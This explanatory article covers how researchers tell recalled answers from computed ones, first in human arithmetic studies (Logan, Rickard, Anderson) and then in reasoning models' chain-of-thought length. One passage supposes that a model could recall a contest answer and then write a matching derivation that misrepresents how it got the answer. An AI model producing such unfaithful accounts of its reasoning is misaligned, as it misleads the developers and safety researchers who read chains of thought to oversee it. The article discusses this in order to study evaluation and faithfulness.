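# Telling recalled answers from computed ones in language model reasoning

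## What is the difference between recalling an answer and working it out?

Someone who has seen a problem before may recall the answer from memory, while someone who computes the answer derives it from the details of the problem. Psychologists have long studied this difference in human arithmetic, and AI researchers now face it in language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

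Most adults say 42 at once when asked for 6 × 7, because they learned it at school. Nearly all of them have to work out 4,317 × 286 by multiplying in parts and adding the results to get 1,234,662. Both answers are correct, and someone who sees only the answers cannot tell which came from memory.

People vary between these two extremes. Sapir-Yogev and Ashkenazi (2025), in *Automatic activation of the shared-digit network*, had students multiply one-digit by two-digit numbers and then asked how they had solved each problem. The students reported plain retrieval for about 45% of the easiest set, which needed no carrying and shared digits with few entries in the multiplication table, and for about 6% of the hardest set. Retrieved answers took 3.4 to 4.0 seconds on average, and calculated answers took 4.5 to 5.2 seconds. Each problem had appeared six times before the students filled in the questionnaire,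 so they may have begun to remember some answers they had first calculated. The psychologist Gordon Logan's theory of practice predicts this shift.

Calculation also involves recall. Anyone who multiplies 4,317 by 286 on paper starts with the units digits, 7 and 6, and recalls that their product is 42. The distinction between recalling an answer and working it out depends on whether the solver had stored the answer to the whole problem.

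### What a language model is

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or digits. Models split numbers differently. For example, Llama 3 treats 286 as one token, while the Qwen models treat it as three (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026, *Close enough?*). During training, the model predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, its training data, and the training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the prediction. The model keeps no copy of the text to consult afterwards. Anything it retains of a problem or a method is in the weights, and nobody can simply inspect them to see whether a given answer is stored there.

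The network consists of layers, each transforming the output of the one before. One run of the input through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces one token. The model adds that token to its input and runs again. The number of layers is fixed, so a forward pass goes through as many layers for 6 × 7 as for 4,317 × 286. To take more steps on a hard problem, the model has to write more tokens. The text it writes before its final answer is its chain of thought. Later passes can use partial products written there, much as a person uses them on paper. A reasoning model is a language model that developers have trained further to write a long chain of thought before answering.

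Whether a model writes out steps or answers at once does not settle whether it computed the answer or recalled it. Bolton and colleagues gave five small models 16,991 multiplications, each as two bare numbers and an equals sign, and allowed ten tokens of output, enough for little more than the answer. One-digit numbers give only 81 products, few enough to store, but there are 810,000 pairs of three-digit numbers and 8,100,000 pairs of a three-digit and a four-digit number, such as 4,317 × 286. One model, Qwen3.5-2B, still got 26.5% of the three-digit pairs right, and its wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit and the correct one were both odd or both even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. A calculation that goes partly wrong inside the network could produce errors like these, but a failed lookup in a table would be unlikely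 to. The odd-even pattern was weaker in the other Qwen models and absent in the Llama and Gemma models, so it is evidence only about Qwen3.5-2B.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) compares two transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on multiplying two four-digit numbers. One was trained in the standard way and failed. The other was first trained with the intermediate steps written out. The researchers gradually removed these steps until the model gave only the answer, and it reached perfect accuracy. Commercial systems can also hand a large multiplication to a calculator program, so a test of what the model itself does has to switch such tools off.

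### Four ways to reach a correct answer

*Item recall* means producing the stored answer to a specific problem seen before, without using the problem's details to derive it. Most adults answer 6 × 7 this way. For language models, item recall is a problem when it happens on test questions. For example, one problem in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for high-school students, asks for the number of points where two intricate curves intersect. The answer is 385, and a model that saw the answer key in training could write 385 without doing any geometry.

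In *solution recall*, the solver reproduces a stored solution, including its steps. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) solves the same problem by dividing a square into 24 rectangles, counting 16 crossings in each and adding one at a corner, which makes 385. A model could recite all of these steps from memory, and its output would look exactly as if it had worked out the answer.

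A solver can also *apply a stored procedure to new values*. For example, a solver using long multiplication to multiply 4,317 by 286 has practised the method many times but has never seen this pair of numbers.

Some problems require a *new combination of procedures*. In a problem from the 2025 examination, twelve letters, A to L, are randomly divided into six pairs, and each pair is written in alphabetical order as a two-letter word. The task is to find the probability that the alphabetically last word contains G. The counting techniques are standard, but a solver new to the problem has to work out how to split it into cases. G is the first letter of the last word in 1,800 of the 10,395 possible pairings, and the second letter in 120, where the word must be FG.

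These labels describe what a solver did, so the same problem can get different labels. A model whose training data included the 2025 answers may answer the letter problem by item recall.

Nearly all the disagreement is about the middle of this range, because solution recall and a practised procedure both draw on stored steps and can produce the same text. Two people may agree on every fact about what the model did, yet one calls it memorization because the method came straight from the training data, while the other calls it reasoning because the numbers were new.

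Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated how much each of 5 million training documents had raised or lowered the probability of two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The models had 7 and 35 billion weights. The estimate approximates the effect of retraining the model without that document. A document that helped with one slope calculation tended to help with slope calculations on different numbers, while each factual question depended on a mostly separate set of documents. The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answer there for 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. They almost never found the answer to a mathematical question there, even when it occurred elsewhere in the 5 million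 documents.

We would expect this if the models had stored a procedure and applied it. But the problems were easy (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear equations), and the researchers chose kinds that the models already got right at least 80% of the time. The result also won't convince a sceptic who counts any use of a stored method as memorization.

Researchers also disagree about when people recall an answer and when they work it out. The traditional view is that adults retrieve the answers to small sums such as 3 + 2 from memory. In *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020) argue that adults may instead count, so quickly and automatically that it looks like retrieval.

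### A working test

The dispute is easier to resolve if we ask whether the answer changes correctly when the problem's details change. Computation here means deriving an answer by steps that use those details. If 286 is replaced with 287, a solver who computes should get 1,238,979, which is 4,317 more than the original product. A recalled answer doesn't depend on the details in this way. If someone altered the curves in the examination problem so that they crossed at a different number of points, a model relying on recall would still write 385. By this test, long multiplication is computation even when it has been heavily drilled in training, and whether or not the steps appear on the page.

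The test should use a changed problem whose answer the solver is unlikely to have stored. When 6 × 7 becomes 6 × 8, a person can answer 48 by recalling another line of the same multiplication table. A wrong answer to the changed problem does not prove recall. An answer that stays the same when it should change is much better evidence of recall than one that changes but is wrong. Qwen3.5-2B got most of the three-digit products wrong, but its answers clearly changed with the numbers.

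Nwadike and colleagues draw different distinctions. They define *memorization* as reproducing a previously seen token sequence almost exactly, which typically works only while the wording stays almost the same. In one of their examples, the task is to name the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. A reader who has never met the term "appeal to ignorance" cannot derive it. *Comprehension* covers associations between tokens that survive paraphrase. Asked where Sammy might go to be where the people are, a model can pick "populated areas" because the words go together. They define *reasoning* as search. The system starts from an input x and passes through a series of states, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and so on. It chooses each step f based on the previous state and halts at the first state sₖ that meets a stopping condition, H(x, sₖ) = 1. Both the path and its length depend on the input.

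Item recall fits what Nwadike and colleagues call memorization, and so does solution recall when it is close to word for word. Combining procedures in a new way is reasoning in their sense. Long multiplication is harder to classify. For numbers of a given length, its steps follow a fixed schedule, so there is no search, but it is hardly an association between words. They might class it as comprehension, as they do "grokking", in which a network fits its training examples and only much later begins to answer unseen ones correctly. By the working test, such a network has begun to compute. They do not apply the search definition strictly, since their examples of reasoning include a school problem about fish clinging to a dolphin, which can be solved with four arithmetic steps in a fixed order.

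The two approaches differ most clearly in how they treat practised problems. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen only three school-style mathematics problems and another that has seen 10,000. The first may have to reason its way through the fourth problem, while the second may solve the 10,001st by something like muscle memory. Their definitions class these as different processes, but the working test counts both as computing, provided that the answers change correctly with the numbers in the problem. The search definition is better for asking how a model would handle an unfamiliar kind of problem. It is too narrow for deciding whether a particular answer was recalled, because a model can derive an answer without searching for a method.

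### Why an evaluator needs to know

People test models to predict how they will do on new problems. If a model recalled the answer 385, its success is no evidence of how it will do on next year's examination. A model could recall answers to any published test because of contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in its training data.

Developers and safety researchers read a model's chain of thought to learn how the model reached its answer. This works only if the chain of thought is faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. If a model recalls 385 and then writes out a count of rectangles to match, every line may be true, but the reader would still be misled about where the answer came from.

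Checking the steps of a solution does not show whether the model recalled it or worked it out. Nwadike and colleagues sort the evidence for claims of reasoning into levels. Level 0 is the score alone, Level 1 adds a written chain of steps that nobody has tested, and at Level 2 a checker goes through each step. They propose two measures for Level 2: the share of steps that pass, averaged over the solutions, and the share of solutions in which every step passes. Correct solutions recited from memory would score 100% on both. They recognise that valid steps may have played no part in producing the answer, and they also recommend altering a step to see whether the final answer changes as it should.

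Researchers use five kinds of evidence to tell recall from computation: how much time (or how many tokens or layers) an answer takes, whether the training data contained it, whether the model still succeeds when the problem is changed, whether it gives remembered answers where they are wrong, and what happens inside the network.

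## How did psychologists tell remembering from calculating in people?

Psychologists could control what people had practised, which is hard to establish for a language model. They invented new kinds of arithmetic, taught people a procedure for solving them, and gave them the same problems dozens of times. At first people had to calculate the answers. If they later began to remember them, the change should show in how long they took, how much their times varied, how they did on unpractised problems and what they reported doing.

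Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, proposed a theory of automaticity, the ease with which people do what they have done many times. Much later work builds on or disputes this theory. Logan argued that practice changes how people do a task, whereas the usual view was that it lets them do the same thing with less attention. In his theory, beginners work through an algorithm, a general procedure such as counting, and with experience they come to remember the answers to particular problems (item recall).

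### A memory for every encounter

The theory makes three main assumptions. Paying attention to a problem is enough to store it in memory, whether or not the person means to remember it. Paying attention to it is also enough to call up whatever the person has stored with it before. Each encounter leaves its own separate record, called an instance, which holds the person's goal, the problem, the person's interpretation of it and the response. Ten encounters with 6 × 7 therefore leave ten instances, whereas in other theories they strengthen a single memory. Logan calls the storing and the calling up obligatory, but they do not always work well. A distracted person may store a poor record, and an old record may come back too slowly to be useful.

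In the race model, the algorithm and memory start together when the problem appears again, and whichever finishes first gives the response. The instances in memory also race each other, because each takes a random time to retrieve and only the first is needed. Practice adds instances but doesn't speed up the algorithm or the retrieval of any single instance. With more instances, it is more likely that one will be retrieved quickly, so the algorithm finishes first less and less often.

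Logan simulated this race between recalling and computing for up to 32 presentations of a problem. The algorithm took 350 to 450 milliseconds on average, and retrieving a single stored instance took 400 or 500. Averaged over all the settings, the algorithm finished first 21% of the time after 16 presentations and 16% after 32. A partly practised person would therefore sometimes recall the answer to a problem and sometimes compute it. We can ask which of the two produced a particular response, but there may be no general answer for the person.

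A single memory that grows stronger with practice would also make people faster, so the assumption that people store each encounter separately needs its own evidence. In one experiment, 48 students judged strings of letters, some of which appeared as many as 16 times. Half the students made the same judgement throughout, either whether the string was a word or whether it was pronounceable. The others alternated between the two. Among those who started with the word judgement, alternating reduced the benefit of repetition, as expected if earlier responses were of little help. Logan then asked everyone how often each string had appeared. The students who had alternated were just as accurate as the rest, so they had kept a record of encounters that did little to speed up their judgements. This counts against theories in which conflicting practice cancels out, but Logan accepts that it does not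 rule out a memory that holds both a strength and separate records.

### Deriving the speed-up

The theory predicts how fast people should improve. Suppose that the time T for one instance to come to mind follows a Weibull distribution, a flexible family of curves for waiting times. The probability that the instance has not arrived by time t is

P(T > t) = exp[−(t/a)^k]

where a sets the scale and k the shape. With k = 1 the curve is exponential, and with k near 5 it looks like a bell curve. In between, it has the lopsided form typical of response times, with a long tail of slow ones.

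Now suppose that there are n instances and that none affects the others. The fastest is still missing at time t only if all n are, so we multiply the probabilities:

P(fastest > t) = {exp[−(t/a)^k]}^n = exp[−n(t/a)^k] = exp[−(t / (a·n^(−1/k)))^k]

This is also a Weibull distribution with the same shape, but its scale is a·n^(−1/k) instead of a. All times in the distribution shrink by the same factor, so the mean and standard deviation are both proportional to n^(−1/k).

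If k = 2 and a single instance takes 2 seconds on average, the factor is 1/√n. The mean falls to 1 second with four instances, 0.5 seconds with 16 and 0.25 seconds with 64. The first three extra instances therefore shorten it by 1 second, and the next twelve by only 0.5 seconds. The standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, from about 1.05 seconds with one instance to about 0.26 with 16.

Psychologists had long known this kind of curve as the power law of practice, and had found it in tasks as different as rolling cigars and proving geometry theorems. They write it as RT = A + B·n^(−c), where RT is response time and A is the part that practice cannot remove, such as the time to see the problem and press a key. In Logan's theory, c is 1/k. Most theories of skill already predicted a power curve for the mean response time, so finding one does not favor Logan's theory over them. His theory's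 distinctive prediction is that the standard deviation falls with the same exponent as the mean.

The derivation leaves out the algorithm, whose times have their own distribution. The curve is therefore only roughly a power function early in practice, although the simulated races fitted one closely. The fastest of many samples approaches a Weibull distribution if the probability of a very short time shrinks as a power function of that time. Logan claims, from a theorem about extreme values, that this happens whenever times are positive, which is a little too broad. The convergence fails for the lognormal distribution, for example, where the probability shrinks faster.

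### Alphabet arithmetic

Logan needed a task in which people begin by counting, as children do when they learn to add. In alphabet arithmetic, people see an equation such as E + 5 = J and decide whether it is true. Beginners count five letters on from E: F, G, H, I, J. They land on J, so the equation is true. Each letter typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to the roughly one second they need for everything else, so a problem with 5 takes 1.2 to 1.5 seconds longer than one with 2.

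Each person practised adding 2, 3, 4 and 5 to ten letters, either A to J or K to T. Every combination had a true version and a false one, in which the answer was off by one letter, making 80 problems. Each problem came up six times in each of 12 sessions, or 72 times in all. For true equations with 2 added, the fitted mean time falls from 2.4 seconds at the first presentation to 0.9 seconds at the 72nd, and the standard deviation falls from 0.83 to 0.21 seconds. Logan forced both curves to have the same exponent, which came out at 0.32. Fitting them separately gave 0.25 for the mean and 0.38 for the standard deviation but hardly improved the fit, so the data are compatible with a single exponent but don't firmly support one.

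By the 12th session, each extra letter added almost no time, so people took about as long over a problem with 5 as over one with 2. In a 13th session, everyone switched to the half of the alphabet they had not practised. Their times rose sharply, and each letter again added about 400 milliseconds. This shows that they had learned something about the particular problems, as the theory predicts. If they had become quicker at counting letters in general, they would have counted quickly through the new ones too.

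Problems with 5 added fit the theory less well. After about 24 presentations, people suddenly began to improve faster, which a smooth power curve does not allow. Several said they had set out to memorize these problems because they were the hardest. Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered A + 5 = F as A. F. Sanders, the name of a psychologist. Fitting separate curves to the presentations up to the 24th and those after it cut the typical error for true equations from 206 to 90 milliseconds. People can evidently decide to memorize an answer, whereas in the strict form of the theory, answers accumulate as a by-product of attention.

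Researchers still use versions of this task. In *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders*, Marinelli, Nardacchione and colleagues (2025) had 202 Italian students write down the letter two places later in the alphabet for each letter in a grid of 36. Twenty grids used the same letters, and two more used different ones. The students got faster along a power curve, but the practice didn't make them faster on the new letters. The researchers had first removed 28 people whose times fitted a power curve badly, which weakens the curve as evidence. The lack of transfer doesn't depend on the curve's shape in the same way.

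### A race or a choice?

In the race model, people calculate and search their memory at the same time. A simpler possibility is that on each trial they do one or the other, and that practice changes only how often they choose memory. An average over many trials would then mix calculated answers with remembered ones.

The two possibilities lead to different patterns. Suppose that someone always takes exactly 5 seconds to calculate and exactly 1.5 seconds to remember, and does each half of the time. The mean is 3.25 seconds, and the standard deviation is 1.75 seconds, although neither process varies at all. In general, let p be the share of calculated answers, T_c and T_m the mean times for calculating and remembering, and V_c and V_m their variances. Then

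mean = p·T_c + (1 − p)·T_m

variance = p·V_c + (1 − p)·V_m + p(1 − p)(T_c − T_m)²

The last term is largest when p is one half. A mixture can therefore make people's times vary more in the middle of practice than at the start, while instance theory predicts that the variability falls steadily. In a race, whichever process finishes first sets the time, so the mean can be no longer than it would be for either process alone.

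Compton and Logan (1991) looked for signs of the race by asking people, after selected alphabet problems, what they had just done. According to *Bending the Power Law* (Rickard, 1997), people said they had counted on 20% of these trials, remembered on 56%, and done both at once on 24%. They mostly reported doing both around the time they were switching from counting to memory, and those trials took longer than remembered ones but less time than counted ones. This is what one would expect if counting and memory run side by side.

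In a follow-up, Compton and Logan gave people more options for describing what they had done, including starting to count and then remembering, and trying to remember and then counting. People then reported doing both at once on only 9% of trials, and about half never reported it. Rickard suspects that many of the earlier reports of "both" came from people who were unsure what they had done and chose the option that seemed closest. Intermediate response times don't establish whether people did both at once either, because someone who counts two letters and then remembers the answer would also take longer than someone who remembers it immediately.

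In Rickard's theory, people carry out only one strategy at a time. He treats each step of an algorithm as a small act of recall. For example, an adult subtracts 4 from 17 by recalling that the difference is 13. People can begin two acts of recall together but cannot complete both. When a person sees a problem, they begin to recall both the final answer and the result of the algorithm's first step, and the stronger recall soon suppresses the other. If the first step is stronger, the person continues the calculation to the end.

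Rickard also does without separate instances. Practice strengthens a single link from the problem to its answer, and this too gives a power law. After m rounds of practice the link has a strength of 1 − q^(m^r), where q is a constant just below 1 and r is about 0.5. If the problem is fully active in memory, i cycles of processing raise the activation of the answer to 1 − q^(i·m^r). The person responds when activation reaches a threshold θ, which takes

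i = [log(1 − θ) / log q] · m^(−r)

cycles. With r = 0.5, four times as much practice halves the time, exactly as in the example with k = 2. A power curve therefore cannot tell us whether people store every encounter separately.

To test the theory, Rickard invented an arithmetic operation, written #. To solve 4 # 17, participants subtracted the first number from the second (17 − 4 = 13), added 1 (13 + 1 = 14) and added the result to the second number (17 + 14 = 31). Some problems left out the second number, as in 4 # __ = 31, and needed a four-step procedure. The main results come from 18 students, who each practised 12 problems 90 times over five sessions. On a third of the trials, they then reported whether they had used the algorithm, retrieved the answer or done something else.

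Calculated answers took about 13 seconds at the beginning, and remembered ones took about 1.2 seconds by the end. From about the 60th exposure on, the students reported retrieval almost every time. For 41% of the problems, the student calculated up to a certain trial and retrieved the answer on every later one. The means and standard deviations for all trials combined deviated systematically from a power curve, but when Rickard separated calculated answers from remembered ones, each set followed its own power curve. Rickard's theory and Logan's each accounted for 94% of the variation, and Rickard's had nine adjustable parameters to Logan's five, so the case for separate curves depends on the systematic deviations from the single curve.

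A second experiment, in which 21 students practised alphabet arithmetic with 3, 5 and 7 added, gives better evidence. If recall and calculation race, calculation takes longer when there are more steps, so students should come to rely on memory earlier in practice for the problems with 7. Instead, they reported retrieval on 79% of trials with 3 and with 5, and on 80% with 7. Once they were retrieving, they were equally fast on all three. Rickard's theory predicts this, because direct recall competes only with the first step of the calculation, which is about equally hard whether two or six more steps follow. This time his model fitted slightly better, with fewer adjustable numbers (10 against 15).

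The result is hard to explain as a race, but it depends on the students' reports, which Rickard used to sort the trials. His list had no option for recalling and calculating at once, although students could choose "something else", and few did. He also concedes that instance theory might still explain the curves if people switch to a better way of memorizing, as Logan suggested for the problems with 5.

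Under both theories, practised people answer from memory, so it makes little difference which is right for a well-drilled problem. It matters more while people are still shifting from calculating to remembering. If the race model is right, someone may recall the answer halfway through a count, so clear signs of calculation would not prove that the calculation produced the answer.

### When calculation itself gets faster

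Under strict instance theory, the algorithm does not improve with practice, but in Rickard's first experiment it did. One student, whom he analysed separately, calculated through all 90 rounds and still got faster along a power curve. Among the other 18, the time for calculated answers fell from 13 seconds to about 3.6 before they stopped calculating. New problems at the end of practice took about 8 seconds, so roughly half of the improvement in calculation carried over to unpractised problems, and the rest was specific to the practised ones. Rickard suggests that some of the general gain occurred because students were probably slower at the start, when they kept looking at the instruction sheet.

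Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, tried to distinguish getting better at using a rule from remembering answers. Their students first memorized eight statements, for example that skydiving was practised on Saturday at 5 p.m. and Monday at 4 p.m. Each statement contained a hidden rule. For skydiving, the second session was always two days later and one hour earlier. The students then saw one of the two times and had to supply the other. If the first session was on Friday at 3, the second was on Sunday at 2.

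The researchers looked for two effects at once. People who remember particular pairs of times should answer faster when a pair repeats. Practising the rule until it becomes an if-then procedure should make people faster in the direction they practised, such as from the first session to the second, even with new pairs. A remembered pair should help equally in both directions, because it contains both times.

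Both effects appeared. In the second experiment, 22 students practised for five days. On the last day, they took 6.14 seconds on repeated pairs and 6.67 on new ones in the practised direction, compared with 6.51 and 6.93 seconds in the reverse direction. The advantage of the practised direction had grown over the days, as expected of a procedure that takes time to form. By then the students could no longer recall 37% of the statements they had started from, yet their error rate on the task was only 3%, so they cannot always have been working by analogy with them. It is less clear why the students were also faster in the practised direction on repeated pairs. Perhaps they often applied the rule even when they could have remembered the answer, since each repeated pair accounted for only a quarter of the practice.

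A third experiment varied the share of repeated problems. Students who had practised only two pairs for each rule took 11.2 seconds on new pairs at the end. Those whose practice was half new pairs took 9.0 seconds, and those who had practised entirely on new pairs took 9.6 seconds. The mix of practice problems thus partly determines how much people come to depend on remembered answers.

Anderson and colleagues conclude that learners have four ways of answering, which overlap in time. Learners begin by analogy with an example, then put the rule into words, then acquire a fast procedure that works in one direction. Meanwhile, they store more and more answers that they can retrieve. Speed alone cannot distinguish the last two, because a person with a well-practiced procedure also answers quickly but, under the working test, is still computing.

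The same doubt extends to the simplest sums. Logan and Rickard think adults remember the answers, while Thevenot and Barrouillet think they may count. Adults take slightly longer over larger sums, and either view can explain this. If they count, each extra step takes a little time. If they remember, they may have met the larger sums less often and have fewer instances to draw on. A mixture of remembering and counting could also explain it. Suppose adults remember 95% of small sums and count out the rest at 400 milliseconds a step. Their average time then rises by 0.05 × 400 = 20 milliseconds per step. Counting every sum at 20 milliseconds a step would produce the same increase.

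The spread of times could separate these last two cases. For a sum that needs four steps, the occasional slow counter takes 1.6 seconds longer on one trial in 20, which alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.35 seconds. The constant fast counter takes 80 milliseconds longer every time, which adds hardly any spread. Other methods that work in the laboratory are of little use here. Adults have already seen every sum of two single digits, so researchers can't test them on new ones. Asking people how they got the answer doesn't help either, because someone who counts too fast to notice will say that it simply came to mind.

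Alphabet arithmetic allows an indirect test, since everybody starts by counting. After 12 sessions, each extra letter added almost no time, which suggests that people were remembering, because even fast counting should take some time per letter. The return of the 400-millisecond delay per letter on new letters is weaker evidence for memory. Logan's transfer session moved people to a different stretch of the alphabet, and someone who had learned to count very quickly from A to J might have to start afresh at K. A stronger test would hold back some problems from the practised stretch, for instance by training people on C + 2 and C + 4 and then giving them C + 3. A fast counter should solve C + 3 as quickly as its neighbours, while someone who relied on memory should slow down.

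### What times, transfer and reports can show

The time added by each extra step is a good sign of calculation when the experimenter knows the procedure and can make it longer. Counting dots is another such procedure. Speelman and Shadbolt (2018), in *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, showed 34 people six patterns of six to eleven dots, 90 times each. Each extra dot added 230 milliseconds to the response time in the first fifth of the session and 66 by the third fifth. The participants had probably begun to recognize the patterns. But there was just one pattern for each number, so they could have learned to look at a few telltale dots, and the experiment included no new patterns to test whether they had also become better at counting. A drop in the time per step shows that people no longer do what they did at first, and researchers need a test on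 new items to find out what they do instead.

The most direct evidence that people recall answers to particular problems comes from transfer tests, which compare a person's performance on new problems with their performance on practised ones. In alphabet arithmetic the difference appears in response time, because people can always go back to counting. In Rickard's experiment it appeared in accuracy too. At the end of practice, students made 2% errors on the practised problems and 28% on new ones. Their error rate in the first session was only 11%, so they may have lost some of their skill with the procedure after they stopped using it. Success on a new problem shows that someone can calculate, but not that they calculated the answers to the old ones.

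Transfer tests are safer with new numbers than with reversed problems, because failure on a reversed problem can mean either recall or a one-way procedure. Rickard also gave 4 # __ = 31 to students who had practised 4 # 17 = __. They did about as badly as on new problems, with 25% errors, and he concluded that memory works only from problem to answer. Anderson and colleagues think memory works both ways, so they treat an advantage in one direction as a sign of a procedure. They cite Rabinowitz and Goldberg's work on alphabet arithmetic, in which people who had practised a few problems such as D + 3 = ? were also quick at G − 3 = ?.

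Any transfer test also requires knowing which items the person has seen before. Logan notes in a footnote that comparing trained with untrained items may diagnose memory-based performance, but that outside the laboratory one often doesn't know the person's history. He knew his own subjects' history only because he had trained them himself. Nobody has such a record for the sums that adults learned at school.

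People's own reports can describe a single trial in a way that response times cannot, but people are not very good at reporting how they reached an answer. Anderson and colleagues asked 15 students after every problem whether they had used an example or a rule. One student said "example" every time for four days and another never did, and the researchers did not believe either. Speelman and Shadbolt asked participants when the repetition of patterns had begun to help, and found no correlation between their answers and the point at which their response times showed that they had stopped counting. Reports carry more weight when response times agree with them. The one student who told Rickard that he was still calculating after 90 rounds had been among the fastest at the start but was the slowest of the 19 by the end.

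## Does the length of a chain of thought behave like thinking time?

Psychologists could use response times to tell recalled answers from calculated ones because people usually remember an answer faster than they can calculate it. To do this with language models, researchers need a quantity that can stand in for response time. Most of them use the number of tokens in the chain of thought.

Seconds would be a poor measure of how long a model thinks. Each forward pass takes nearly the same amount of work whatever the problem, though the work rises slowly as the text gets longer. The time this takes depends on the chips and how many other requests they are handling. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* nevertheless timed six models on multiple-choice questions about oral surgery. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, took a median of 0.2 seconds whether its answer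 was right or wrong. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took 2.0 seconds when it was right and 2.5 when it was wrong. It probably wrote more before its wrong answers, which a token count would have shown without the noise from the servers.

Token counts are not equivalent across models, because models split text differently. Several companies also hide the chain of thought but still bill for it, so Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* counts the billed tokens, which include the final answer. A token count also gives only the number of forward passes and leaves out any differences between them, which measures of depth try to capture.

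### People's seconds and models' tokens

The best-known comparison is *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2025). An early version covered four kinds of reasoning, and the version published in PNAS in November 2025 covered seven: arithmetic in digits, arithmetic in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about short scenarios, and puzzles from a test called ARC. In an ARC puzzle, the solver works out how one coloured grid turns into another and applies the same change to a new grid.

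The researchers gave the same problems to people and to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. They timed the people but counted the tokens in R1's chain of thought, because processing time depends more on the hardware than on the model's effort (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Within each task, they checked whether problems that took people longer also had longer chains of thought. Davidson (2026), in *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, reports correlations from 0.34 to 0.89, and Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, report an average of 0.57. At that average, one measure accounts for about a third of the variation in the other (0.57² ≈ 0.32).

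The researchers also compared whole tasks and found a correlation of 0.97 between the average time and the average number of tokens for each. Arithmetic was the least demanding task for both people and the model, and ARC was the most. This correlation is higher, but it comes from only seven tasks, which differ in many ways at once, including how much there is to read.

Three letters to PNAS disputed what the correlations mean. Vankov and colleagues varied the reasoning effort setting of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. The setting had almost no effect on accuracy in five of six tasks, and the model wrote at length even about 2 + 2. They concluded that the model may have learned how much text goes with each kind of problem, instead of doing more work when a problem needs it. De Varda and colleagues replied that chain-of-thought length is linked to accuracy and grows with several features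 that make arithmetic harder.

Hu suggested that the text of a chain of thought may help the model produce what comes next without describing the computation behind it. De Varda and colleagues replied that a chain of thought need not be faithful for its length to predict how long people take. People's own accounts of their thinking are not fully reliable either. Dujmović argued that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues agreed, and said they were claiming a similarity in how much work problems take, not in how people and models solve them.

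These last two replies defend the correlation but make it less useful for detecting recall. If the length of a chain of thought need not reflect the computation behind it, a long chain does not prove that the model computed its answer. The letter from Vankov and colleagues raises the more relevant possibility that a model has learned how much to write for each kind of problem, which it could do whether it computes or recalls the answer.

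### Does the length respond to effort settings?

Hu and Wang then gave six of the seven tasks, all but ARC, to GPT-OSS-120B and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B at low, medium and high effort. The match with human times hardly changed. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.893 at low effort, 0.887 at medium and 0.892 at high. They conclude that training determines how many tokens a model uses on each problem, and that the effort setting only limits the total.

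The evidence for this is weak. On arithmetic, the models wrote about as much at high effort as at low, and on the other tasks the effort setting changed the length only modestly. Hu and Wang point out that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting does not change the length. Their statistical test compared 12 pairs of correlations and was inconclusive.

On harder problems, effort settings matter more. OpenAI charts the same two models' accuracy against the length of their responses at the three settings. The length axis runs from 2,000 to 16,000 tokens for contest mathematics and up to 32,000 for advanced science questions. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* estimates that GPT-5's reasoning costs nearly 30 times as much at low effort as at minimal effort, and about 100 times as much at medium. Hu and Wang's "ceiling, not dial" therefore describes how two models behave on problems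 that need little text.

Their arithmetic comparisons are more useful. They compared addition with subtraction, sums with and without a carry, problems with two and three numbers, and problems with one-digit and two-digit numbers. The models wrote more for the harder version in 47 of 48 comparisons. However, this total counts each comparison once per effort setting, and the settings barely changed the output, so there are really only 16 distinct comparisons. Extra numbers or digits also give a model more to copy out, which would lengthen the text without any calculation.

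Carrying is a better test, because 27 + 45 requires a carry and 23 + 45 doesn't, yet both take the same amount of writing. People were reliably slower on problems with a carry when the problems were in digits, but not when they were in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern. For the two models together, the effect of carrying in digits fell just short of significance.

Hu and Wang describe the models' behaviour as "compiled rather than online", meaning that a model learns in training how much work each kind of problem takes and does not decide this each time. They compare it with human skill, citing both Logan, whose theory is about remembered answers, and Anderson, whose theory also allows for fast procedures. The token counts are consistent with both remembered answers and compiled procedures, but only a model using a compiled procedure would be computing its answers.

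Hu and other colleagues also found that when developers train a smaller model to imitate a reasoning model's chains of thought, the average correlation with human times drops from 0.64 to 0.34. Imitating the text is evidently not enough to preserve the match. The original models had also learned from rewards for correct answers, so they probably didn't simply copy the lengths of their chains from examples.

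### New tasks and new material

The form of a syllogism partly reveals how hard it is. A model could learn to write more for premises with "some" and "not" than for premises with "all", without working any harder. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, therefore chose a task with no such markers. Abductive reasoning means finding the best explanation for incomplete evidence. In one of the 160 items, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and the performers later have to pass something off as part of the act. The solver decides whether the better explanation is that Alec jumped up in front of everyone or that Alec's phone rang during a performance.

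The 120 participants took longer over longer items, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlations for seven reasoning models ranged from 0.23 to 0.55. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, reached 0.20 when told to think step by step. This was not significantly lower than R1's 0.33, so the experiment doesn't settle how much the special training of reasoning models contributes to the correlation. A single run was also a noisy measure. Averaging 25 runs, with tokens chosen somewhat randomly, raised the correlation for GPT-OSS-20B from 0.41 to 0.55.

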